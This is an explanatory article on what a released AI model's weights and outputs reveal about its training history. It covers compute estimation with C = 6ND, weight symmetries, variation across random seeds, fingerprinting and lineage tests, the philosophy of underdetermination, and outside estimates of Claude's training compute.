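# How far a finished AI model reveals the way it was trained

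## Why one finished model can have many possible training histories

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file of numbers together with a short program for using them. There are usually billions of these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they determine what text the model produces from a given input. Training starts with random weights. A computer runs the model on a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted the next token (a word or word fragment), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, in case a machine fails or a later stretch of training goes wrong. The model that a company releases is the checkpoint it chose to keep.

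A model's training history is everything that led to its final weights: the starting point, the data, the settings, the computing power, and any earlier models the developer used. A regulator may want this history to learn how much computing went into a model, a company may want it to check whether a rival copied its weights, and two states that had agreed to limit training would each want it to check on the other. Such outsiders often have only the finished model file, and sometimes only the model's answers. People disagree about how much of the history can be worked out from these.

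### Training stages and the rule C = 6ND

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of general text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training software strengthens whatever produced the better ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of the pretraining effort; the largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. The stages have since become harder to separate. Erben, Negele and colleagues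 (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain that developers now train on text that other models generated and update their models so often that a new model is hard to tell from a modified old one.

The usual unit for training effort is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

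C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of six. Running the model forward over one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about 4 more. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Six times 8 × 10⁹ times 36 × 10¹² is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure *UberWeb* (2026) lists for the model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its full rated speed, so this training would have kept about 9,000 such chips busy for a week at that speed, which real training never quite reaches.

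The rule is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the factor. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model has to write the text before it can learn from it. The accounting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a factor of 8, or 10 if a second, reference copy of the model also has to process the text. These corrections change the factor of 6 by no more than about twofold. The correction for mixture-of-experts models can be far larger, because they use only some of their weights on any one token and N should count only those. An outsider who has the model can still make this correction, since the program that runs the weights also fixes how many of them each token uses. The file therefore reveals N but not D, which is a much bigger problem. *UberWeb* lists four open models with about 3 billion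 parameters each. Their developers used 1, 9, 11 and 15 trillion tokens, so the compute runs from 1.8 × 10²² to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifteenfold spread among files of about the same size. Performance helps somewhat in estimating D, since a better model has probably seen more tokens, but better data and better methods improve performance too.

### From histories to weights

Even if an inspector has every digit of the weights, several training histories could have produced them. Each update depends only on the current weights, a few running averages that the training software stores with them, and the next batch of data, regardless of how the weights reached their current values. For example, if one developer trains a model for three months, someone else could obtain the state of that run from a day before the end and repeat the last day with the same data and software. Both can finish with identical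 files, even though the first developer did ninety times as much training.

The final weights also don't reveal failed runs and abandoned branches, which contribute nothing to them but may have cost more than the run that succeeded. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) treats the ambiguity as a real obstacle. He proposes a way to check rules on large training runs in which developers store a transcript of each run (data, settings, intermediate checkpoints). The check has to establish that repeating the transcript would give the weights in question and that no other valid transcript would.

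Different training histories can produce nearly identical weights more easily than exactly identical ones, because a small change to the last day's data changes the weights only slightly. The possible histories are still limited, since two runs that start from different random numbers normally end with very different weights, even when the models behave alike.

### From weights to behaviour

Many different settings of the weights compute the same thing, and a very small network is enough to show it. Let it have one input x, two hidden units A and B, and one output y. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive and passes on zero if it is not (engineers call this function ReLU). The output is a weighted sum of the two:

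A = ReLU(2x − 1), B = ReLU(−x + 3), y = 4A + 5B

For x = 2 this gives A = 3, B = 1 and y = 17. The file lists each unit's incoming weight, constant and outgoing weight in turn: 2, −1, 4, −1, 3, 5. If we swap the hidden units so that B comes first, with each keeping its own three numbers, the file contains −1, 3, 5, 2, −1, 4. The number in every position has changed, but y is the same as before for every x, because the order in which we add two terms doesn't affect the sum.

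A layer of d hidden units has d! such orderings (d factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to d). For ten units that is about 3.6 million. For a thousand it is a number with 2,568 digits, and the counts for separate layers multiply together, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes, tracing the observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. Rescaling gives more freedom. If A's incoming weight and constant are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight is divided by ten, the unit's numbers become 20, −10 and 0.4, and for x = 2 its contribution is still 0.4 × 30 = 12. This works for ReLU but not for smoother functions such as the sigmoid, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have similar freedoms. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural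 Network Parameter Spaces* that every output stays the same if the parallel "heads" of an attention layer are reordered, or if a matrix is applied to one part of a head and cancelled in another.

The enormous counts are a little misleading about what an inspector can find out, though, because relabelling is easy to undo in principle. Sorting the hidden units by a fixed rule makes all the relabelled copies of a network identical. Some architectures allow little freedom beyond that. Zhao and colleagues review theorems which say that, under certain conditions, two networks built with the tanh function can compute the same function only if their weights are the same apart from reordering and flips of sign. ReLU networks allow more freedom. For instance, a hidden unit whose output is always zero can have quite different weights without affecting the result. Still, exact functional equivalence,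 meaning the same output for every possible input, is a demanding condition, and in these simpler architectures someone who knew a network's output on every input would often know nearly everything about its weights.

In practice, an inspector can test only approximate functional equivalence, where two models agree to within a stated tolerance on a stated set of inputs. Models can meet this much looser standard even if no relabelling would turn one into the other. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared fifty transformers trained on the same problem about elliptic curves. On average, two of them agreed on 99.2% of the test cases, and no pair fell below 98.8%. The remaining disagreements looked like small independent errors around one shared function. Yet the models' weights were far apart and separated by large barriers, meaning that blending the weights of two good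 models produced a bad one. Models have far more room to differ on open-ended text than on a narrow problem with right answers. But the result does show that models' weights can differ greatly even when their behaviour provides almost no evidence to tell them apart, so an inspector who has the weights is better placed than one who can only question the model.

### Run compute, lineage compute and minimum compute

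The compute a model took can reasonably be defined in at least three ways. Run compute is what the developer used in the last training run only. Lineage compute adds the compute used for everything that run built on: earlier checkpoints, teacher models (models whose outputs served as training material) and the generation of that material. Minimum compute is the least anyone would need to make a model with the same behaviour, given stated methods and starting material.

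In a hypothetical example, two different training histories could have produced the same 10-billion-parameter model, apart from differences too small for an inspector to detect. In the first, the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, starting from random parameters. In the second, the developer took an existing checkpoint of the same size, already trained on 10 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 20 billion tokens written by a teacher model, which had 500 billion parameters and had been trained on 20 trillion tokens. The example also assumes that the best known methods could now reach the same behaviour from scratch with a third of the data.

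| Compute in FLOP | Trained from scratch | Built on earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Run compute | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Lineage compute | 6 × 10²³ | 6.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Minimum compute, starting from nothing | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Minimum compute, with the checkpoint and the teacher's text to hand | at most 1.2 × 10²¹ | at most 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The model trained from scratch used 500 times as much run compute as the other model, but only about a hundredth as much lineage compute. For the model built on earlier ones, lineage compute is 50,000 times run compute, and nearly all of it went into training the teacher. The example is deliberately extreme, because the last run only makes final adjustments to an almost complete model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction in compute when a developer reuses earlier models, and they warn that such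 estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this reduction.

Minimum compute is the same in both columns because it depends on the model's behaviour and not on its past. It also falls over time because, as Heim and Koessler note, better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given performance. It is the only one of the three that an outsider could hope to estimate from the finished model alone, and it sets a lower bound on lineage compute. A whole lineage, counted from the first random numbers, is one way of making the model from nothing, so its compute cannot be lower than the minimum for starting from nothing. An outsider's estimate of that minimum gives a reliable bound provided that the outsider knows about the methods the developer used, which is a large assumption. Run compute has no such lower bound, because a developer who starts from a good enough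 checkpoint can use almost no compute.

Lineage compute cannot be added up across models without counting some training more than once. If a hundred models learn from one teacher, each model's lineage includes the teacher's full training.

### Do past events leave enough traces?

Philosophers of science call the inspector's difficulty underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible histories equally well. Geologists and palaeontologists face this all the time because they cannot rerun the past, and two philosophers have argued about how serious the problem is for them.

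Carol Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, is optimistic about working out the past from its traces. Cleland relies on what David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination, the idea that a past event typically has many effects, and that small, separate subsets of them would each be enough to show it happened. When a baseball breaks a window, for example, a handful of the glass is enough to tell that a window broke. Hiding a crime is hard because wiping away one footprint leaves the other footprints, the fingerprints, the bits of skin and the disturbed dust. Faking evidence of a different past is hard too, because the faking usually leaves its own traces. Historical scientists therefore look for a "smoking gun", a trace that favours one of the available explanations over its rivals. Iridium in the rock layer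 from the time the dinosaurs died out narrowed the explanations to volcanoes and an asteroid impact, and shocked quartz, which volcanoes do not produce, then convinced most geologists that there had been an impact. Cleland grants that traces fade and may eventually vanish.

Derek Turner replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that Cleland's conclusion does not follow, because traces may exist without being useful to anyone, and some processes destroy them. Turner's later paper uses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a ball is dropped from the rim of a bowl. Once the ball has come to rest at the bottom, its position carries no information about where on the rim it started. Turner's own example of a lost fact was the colour of dinosaurs, but within a few years palaeontologists had found pigment-bearing structures in fossil feathers and inferred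 from their shape that one small dinosaur had a reddish-brown striped tail. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015), Turner concedes that he was wrong about this example but does not adopt the optimists' view. He argues that how much information a process preserves is an empirical question, to be settled by studying each process, and that general arguments are worth little in either direction. Adrian Currie, in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back* (2020), doubts that underdetermination is the right way to frame the problem, because so much depends on how people generate, curate and manage their data.

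Turner's advice seems right for AI models, where researchers can study the process directly by training models and then trying to recover how they trained them. The bowl analogy fits these models only partly. The fifty transformers ended up behaving alike, as the ball ends up in the same place, but their weights stayed far apart. Turner also cites a theorem, used by Sober and Mike Steel, that information about the past decays exponentially if each state of a process depends only on the one before it and if, roughly speaking, any state can eventually lead to any other. Training meets the first condition but quite possibly fails the second, since developers usually make the updates smaller and smaller and then stop.

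Cleland's argument also needs some care. A training run leaves many traces besides the weights, such as electricity bills, chip orders, server logs and the memories of staff, and an inspector who has only the weights can't use them.

One position is that a finished model supports at best a lower bound on the compute used to train it. Its behaviour shows that developers used at least that much, but nothing in the file can exclude a longer or more expensive history, or reveal how the total divides between the last developer and earlier ones. The opposing position is that this gives too much weight to what is merely possible. Real developers have budgets and deadlines, and disguising a history takes money or reduces performance, and leaves marks of its own. *FNF* (2026) compared patterns of internal activity in Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat with those in other models. Fine-tuned descendants matched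 it closely, while OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber, which have the same architecture but were trained separately on other data, showed unrelated patterns. This is some evidence that histories leave marks, but these marks show ancestry and give no figure for compute, so both positions could be correct about different parts of a history.

Cleland's point about the perfect crime is that the criminal has to erase each trace separately. Much depends on whether this also applies to the traces of a model's training. A single further round of training changes every weight at once, and training a new model on the old one's answers keeps none of the old weights. Only experiments and actual disputes can show whether the traces disappear along with the old weights, and how hard it is for a developer to remove them.

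## Repeated training runs: how alike and how different the resulting models are

At least two steps in training are random. The software picks the starting weights at random and shuffles the training text. A single number, the seed, usually determines both, because computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that gives the same series whenever it starts from the same seed. If a developer changes only the seed and trains again, the two models share a recipe (the same architecture, data, settings and compute), and only the random choices differ. An inspector needs such repeated runs as a baseline, because if two models differ no more than repeated runs do, the difference is no evidence that they came from different recipes.

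### Fifty runs of one recipe

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine small language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and added them to one existing model per size, for fifty in all. Every run used the same code, settings and collection of English text, and processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 updates. Only the starting weights and the order of the text varied. Models of the same size had similar final accuracies on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the 410-million-parameter models. In those two runs, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, had suddenly jumped.

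Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with simple statistics, such as the average size and spread of its weights. In the two bad runs, these statistics diverged from those of the other eight long before accuracy fell. The researchers needed checkpoints from at least the first 120,000 updates to predict a run's final performance, so someone with only the finished model could not use this method.

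Similar accuracy doesn't mean the same answers. Two models that each get 70% of the questions right might miss exactly the same questions, or they might miss entirely different ones and disagree on 60% of the test. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore measured agreement answer by answer with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

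A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers. Agreement between seeds rose to about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5 for the rest of the run. The researchers attribute the early rise to all the models choosing the same wrong default answers. On questions with four options, if the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs of the same recipe agree on 62.5% of questions.

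### How far the scores move

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter architecture of Meta's Llama 2, each on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

| Test | Task | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across the ten runs (points) |
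|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likely continuation of a passage | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| COPA | Choose a cause or an effect | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from test length, since a few lucky answers matter more among 100 questions than among 10,000. Measures closer to the training loss varied less between runs. On HumanEval, the models' loss on the correct programs varied by under 1% of its average, while the share of problems they solved varied by about 15% of its average. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on many tests varied greatly but HellaSwag scores and the loss on Wikipedia text were fairly stable.

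These runs are small by current standards. By the 6ND rule, each of the ten 7-billion-parameter models took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, roughly 1/200 of the compute used for Qwen3-8B. Few developers would pay to repeat a frontier run ten times just to estimate a standard deviation.

Differences between random seeds can hide the effect of extra training, which makes it harder to estimate compute from test scores. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, varying the starting weights and the order of the text. For five of the runs, they compared the model after one million updates with the same model after two million, or twice the pretraining compute. Accuracy on a large test of whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, a small but statistically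 clear gain. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.5% on a smaller test of the same kind and fell from 86.1% to 86.0% on a test of recognising paraphrases, but neither change stood out from the noise. An inspector with one BERT model and these three scores could easily have missed a factor of two in compute. This suggests that test scores can be an imprecise measure of compute, though BERT is a small, old model and harder tests would probably separate the two stages better.

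### Unusual inputs

A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test questions but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this problem widely known. Sellam and colleagues cite it for the finding that copies of one architecture differ substantially on "stress tests", which are questions chosen to be unlike the training data.

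Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 BERT models further, several times over, on the sentence test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They then counted how often two of the resulting models gave the same answer. On ordinary questions, models from different pretraining runs agreed 90.1% of the time. Agreement fell to 81.9% on questions designed so that a shortcut, such as relying on shared words, gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor thanked the lawyer" uses the same words as "the lawyer thanked the doctor" but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on these questions varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

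Pairs of models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often than pairs that did not, by 3.5 points on the ordinary questions and 6.4 points on the misleading ones. The misleading questions were therefore nearly twice as informative about whether two models had a common origin. A few hundred questions would distinguish the two averages, but a particular pair can be far from the average, and an inspector would need to know how far before drawing any conclusion about that pair.

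Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked for the same effect in the probabilities that models give to the next word. They took five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and compared them by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up, over all possible next tokens w, how far model Q's probability falls short of or exceeds model P's:

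KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

The divergence is zero when P and Q give identical probabilities. If P gives "mat" 80% and "rug" 20%, and Q gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09. If Q instead gives them 1% and 99%, it is about 3.2.

The models became more alike while they were learning how common each word is, moved apart when they began to use context, and then slowly converged again. The larger models converged again faster, and the smallest hardly did. By the end of training, the models agreed closely on frequent words. On rare words they were further apart than before training, when they all gave nearly equal probabilities to everything. This supports the idea that an inspector should look at rare inputs, but the trend with size counts against it, because the differences may be much harder to find in much larger models if the trend continues. The experiment stopped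 at 410 million parameters, so it can't show whether it does.

### Recognising a particular run

Models trained with different seeds write differently enough that a classifier can tell their ordinary writing apart more often than chance, at least when the models are small. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three 1-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens with different seeds. The models' test scores were nearly the same (on HellaSwag, 52.2%, 51.4% and 52.0%). They then trained a classifier on a million texts from each model to identify which model had written a new text. It was right 46% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. A classifier that only counted words was right 44.5% of the time, so most of the difference was in how often the models used particular words.

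The classifier is right about a single text only 46% of the time, but an inspector can collect many texts. If its errors are independent and fall evenly on the two wrong models, a vote over a hundred texts picks the right model about 97% of the time. A greater limitation is that the method needs a lot of labelled text from every candidate. It can only pick a model from a known set, and can't show how an unfamiliar model was trained. The traces were also weaker when Suzuki and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens instead of 100 billion.

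Starting weights leave a trace inside the network too. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random strings of tokens to untrained transformers. A 1.2-billion-parameter network with a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens predicted one particular token for about 6% of the strings, and the same architecture with another seed predicted a different token for about 10% of them. Training weakens this bias without removing it. Their test, SeedPrint, compares two models using internal dimensions that respond strongly in both. For each dimension, it ranks the random inputs by how strongly they activate it in each model, then checks whether the two models' rankings agree more than expected by chance.

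Li and colleagues trained four small models on the same text in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, and in every case the probability of so strong a match between unrelated networks was below 0.3%. When they compared trained models with the starting weights of other runs, that probability was always at least 3.5%, above their 1% threshold for a match. Four models is a small sample, and the test requires access to a network's internals and something to compare it with. Still, the result is good evidence that training on the same data does not erase the traces of a network's starting weights.

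### Models from different developers

Models from separate companies can often choose the same wrong answers, even though companies use different data, architectures and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, matched on 97% of their joint errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of theirs, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

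That pair may have a connection that nobody has announced. Both models may also have fallen back on the same default answer whenever they failed to work out a question, which would produce the same figure without any shared history. The match alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and an inspector who ranked pairs by agreement would have put this pair, which has no known connection, above one that does. The same study found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so this kind of evidence may get weaker as models improve.

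Models sometimes give the same wrong answer because the test is flawed. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models studied missed the same 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did so on six more. The study traced this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

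Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their interest was in whether one model can check another's work, but their measurements also bear on ancestry. They gave the models true and false claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is

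p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models make exactly the same ones. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. The correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families.

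The gap is real but of little use for identifying a family. If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 means that they share errors on 9.8% of the claims, and a correlation of 0.26 means 8.2%. In the data, the averages were 9.8% and 8.9%, but individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An inspector who found that two models shared errors on a tenth of the claims would learn almost nothing about whether they were related. Reading the models' internal activity didn't help either, because errors were about as correlated there (0.28 on average) as in the written answers (0.25).

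Ordinary writing separates developers much better. Given a text from one of six public model families, Suzuki and colleagues' classifier identified the right family 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could distinguish even differently adapted versions of one base model, although less reliably after they altered the wording and other surface features. Models that choose the same answers on a test can still have recognisable habits of phrasing.

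### Matching the units of two networks

An inspector who has the weights can compare them directly, but the arbitrary order of the hidden units makes this harder. For example, the file for the two-unit network from the previous section contains 2, −1, 4, −1, 3, 5, and the relabelled copy contains −1, 3, 5, 2, −1, 4. Both give y = 15 for x = 0. Averaging the two files position by position gives 0.5, 1, 4.5, 0.5, 1, 4.5, a network that gives y = 9 for the same input. If we first put the copy's units back in the original order, the average is the original network.

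Aligning two trained networks means reordering the units of one to match those of the other. The matching order isn't known in advance, so a program records how each unit responds to a set of inputs, pairs each unit in the first network with the unit in the second that behaves most like it, and reorders the second network accordingly. If blending the two networks' weights then gives a model about as good as the originals, the networks had learned much the same solution with their units in a different order.

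Reordering one network's units to match another's can fail for several reasons. One network may use two units for what the other does with one, or the networks may have different widths. In a transformer, an attention head's matrices can also change in ways that leave its output unchanged, and reordering does not undo those changes. Nor can reordering make two models identical if they give different answers, so the PolyPythias runs, with their κ of about 0.5, could at best be aligned approximately.

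Another approach compares two networks without matching their units. It records how similar the first network's internal activity is for every pair of inputs in a set, does the same for the second, and compares the two tables of similarities, which don't depend on the order of the units. REEF, a test of this kind, gives a score near 1 when the tables agree. Li and colleagues found scores above 0.99 between Llama 2 and five models that Meta or other developers had built from it. They also trained a small model on web text and then on computer code, and it scored only 0.557 against the version from before the code training. An unrelated model, started from a different seed and trained in the same two stages, scored slightly higher against that version, at 0.580, apparently because the score reflected the kind of data more than ancestry.

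Comparisons that depend on the order of the units can be more informative about ancestry. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal direction associated with refusing a request. The average similarity among eight independently trained models was below 0.01, as one would expect if each run orders its units differently. Further training changes the weights but leaves each unit in its place, so a descendant keeps its parent's order, which two independent runs would practically never share by chance. Lineage tests rely on inherited details like this. An owner could reorder the units, but matching them to the parent's units would largely undo that. The paired weights of a recent copy would then be nearly equal, much closer than matching can be expected to bring the weights of two separate runs.

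## Claude models and the outside estimates of their training compute

Matching the units of two networks requires both model files. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells access to them over the internet but does not release their files. Outsiders therefore have to estimate a Claude model's training compute from its abilities, price and speed, and from whatever they can learn about the company's chips. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed just enough to show that many of these estimates had been too high.

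### The disclosure of 4 December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of the Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post explaining why he thought loss was a poor basis for limits on AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this loss and stop at each one until they could monitor their models well enough. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's post also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure is about 60 times the training compute of Qwen3-8B. California's and New York's AI laws use the same figure as a threshold, which Anthropic now wants to lower.

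Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. The Chinese technology site ITHome covered his post in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had already corrected one outsider in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the correction on his blog. As a rough check, if an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of 10²⁶.

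Anthropic did not say which of the 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP or give a figure for any of them. Each generation of Claude includes small, cheap models, so the statement that most fall below this level could be true even if several of the largest took far more. A commenter on the online essay *my picture of the present in ai* had suggested that Claude Mythos was plausibly big enough to make use of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the disclosure doesn't contradict this.

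The company didn't explain its accounting method either. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It is still unclear whether the total includes earlier checkpoints, or the compute that other models used to write training text. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Machine Heart, describes the figure as the compute of a single training run. It adds that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. If the article's description of the figure is right, Anthropic disclosed something close to run compute, and the lineage compute of the same models could be well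 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Rebuilding one outside estimate

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, states his assumptions clearly enough for others to repeat the calculation. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models have 650 billion active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token, and that Anthropic trained them on 120 tokens per active parameter. After the disclosure, in backslashN's thread, he lowered these guesses to about 450 billion and 60. The rule C = 6ND converts each pair of guesses into an estimate of total training compute.

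| | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Chip utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Size of the training cluster, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute in FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

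The total falls by a factor of about 4.2. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of 2, and the smaller model accounts for the remaining 2.1 because it reduces both N and the number of tokens. Nesov changed his assumptions in response to the disclosure, so the revised figure isn't independent evidence that Opus 4 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The difference between the two estimates is more useful for showing how much an outsider has to guess.

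Outsiders estimate the number of active parameters largely from the price. A model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter to process a token, so the price of a token, minus the company's profit, indicates how much computing it involves. Outsiders have to guess both the profit margin and the utilisation, which is the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. In a simplified example, a chip rated at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 1.3 × 10¹⁵ at 65% utilisation. A model with 650 billion active parameters needs 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so the chip processes 1,000 tokens per second. At 40% utilisation, the chip processes the same number of tokens per second for a model with 400 billion active parameters. The cost per token is the same, so outsiders can't distinguish the two models by price.

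Prices are even weaker evidence of the number of training tokens. Nesov's ratios of tokens to parameters are guesses at the compute-optimal ratio, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. This ratio depends on the architecture, and his figures are for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token. Developers also deliberately train small models on more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter.

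Estimates based on the chips used depend on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits and BF16 in 16. An operation counts as one FLOP in both formats, but an H100 performs about twice as many per second in FP8. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, 50,000 H100s perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8, and 25,000 perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ in BF16. The same time and utilisation therefore give results close to both of Nesov's totals. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and days but guessed the wrong format would be off by about a factor of two.

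Continued pretraining makes it unclear which training a model's compute total should include. Based on the published loss curves, Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep training the same pretrained model and build later releases on later checkpoints. Suppose Anthropic started with Opus 4, as described in the revised estimate, and increased its training tokens by half. If Anthropic counted only the extra training, the new version's total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below 10²⁶. Counting all the training since the random starting weights would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above 10²⁶.

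The model's abilities can also fit both estimates if Anthropic's methods achieve with 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP what Nesov originally expected to take four times as much compute. Nobody outside the company can observe this efficiency directly.

### When ability sets a lower bound on compute

An estimate based on ability starts from the compute that other developers needed to train a model that performs as well. Suppose the most efficient known method needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some test score from scratch. A developer who reached that score with the same method must have a lineage compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with a secret method four times as efficient could have reached it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The outsider's figure is therefore a lower bound only if it assumes the best methods that anyone had when the model was trained.

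Outsiders usually want the most likely figure, not the lowest possible one, so they seldom assume the best possible methods. Nesov's original estimate was of this kind. Such estimates can be too high or too low. If the errors were random, we would expect a mix of both, but Anthropic reports that the estimates for Claude were typically too high. According to IT之家, McCandlish's view is that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. That would explain the pattern, since rules of thumb from other companies' models would then overestimate the compute behind Claude.

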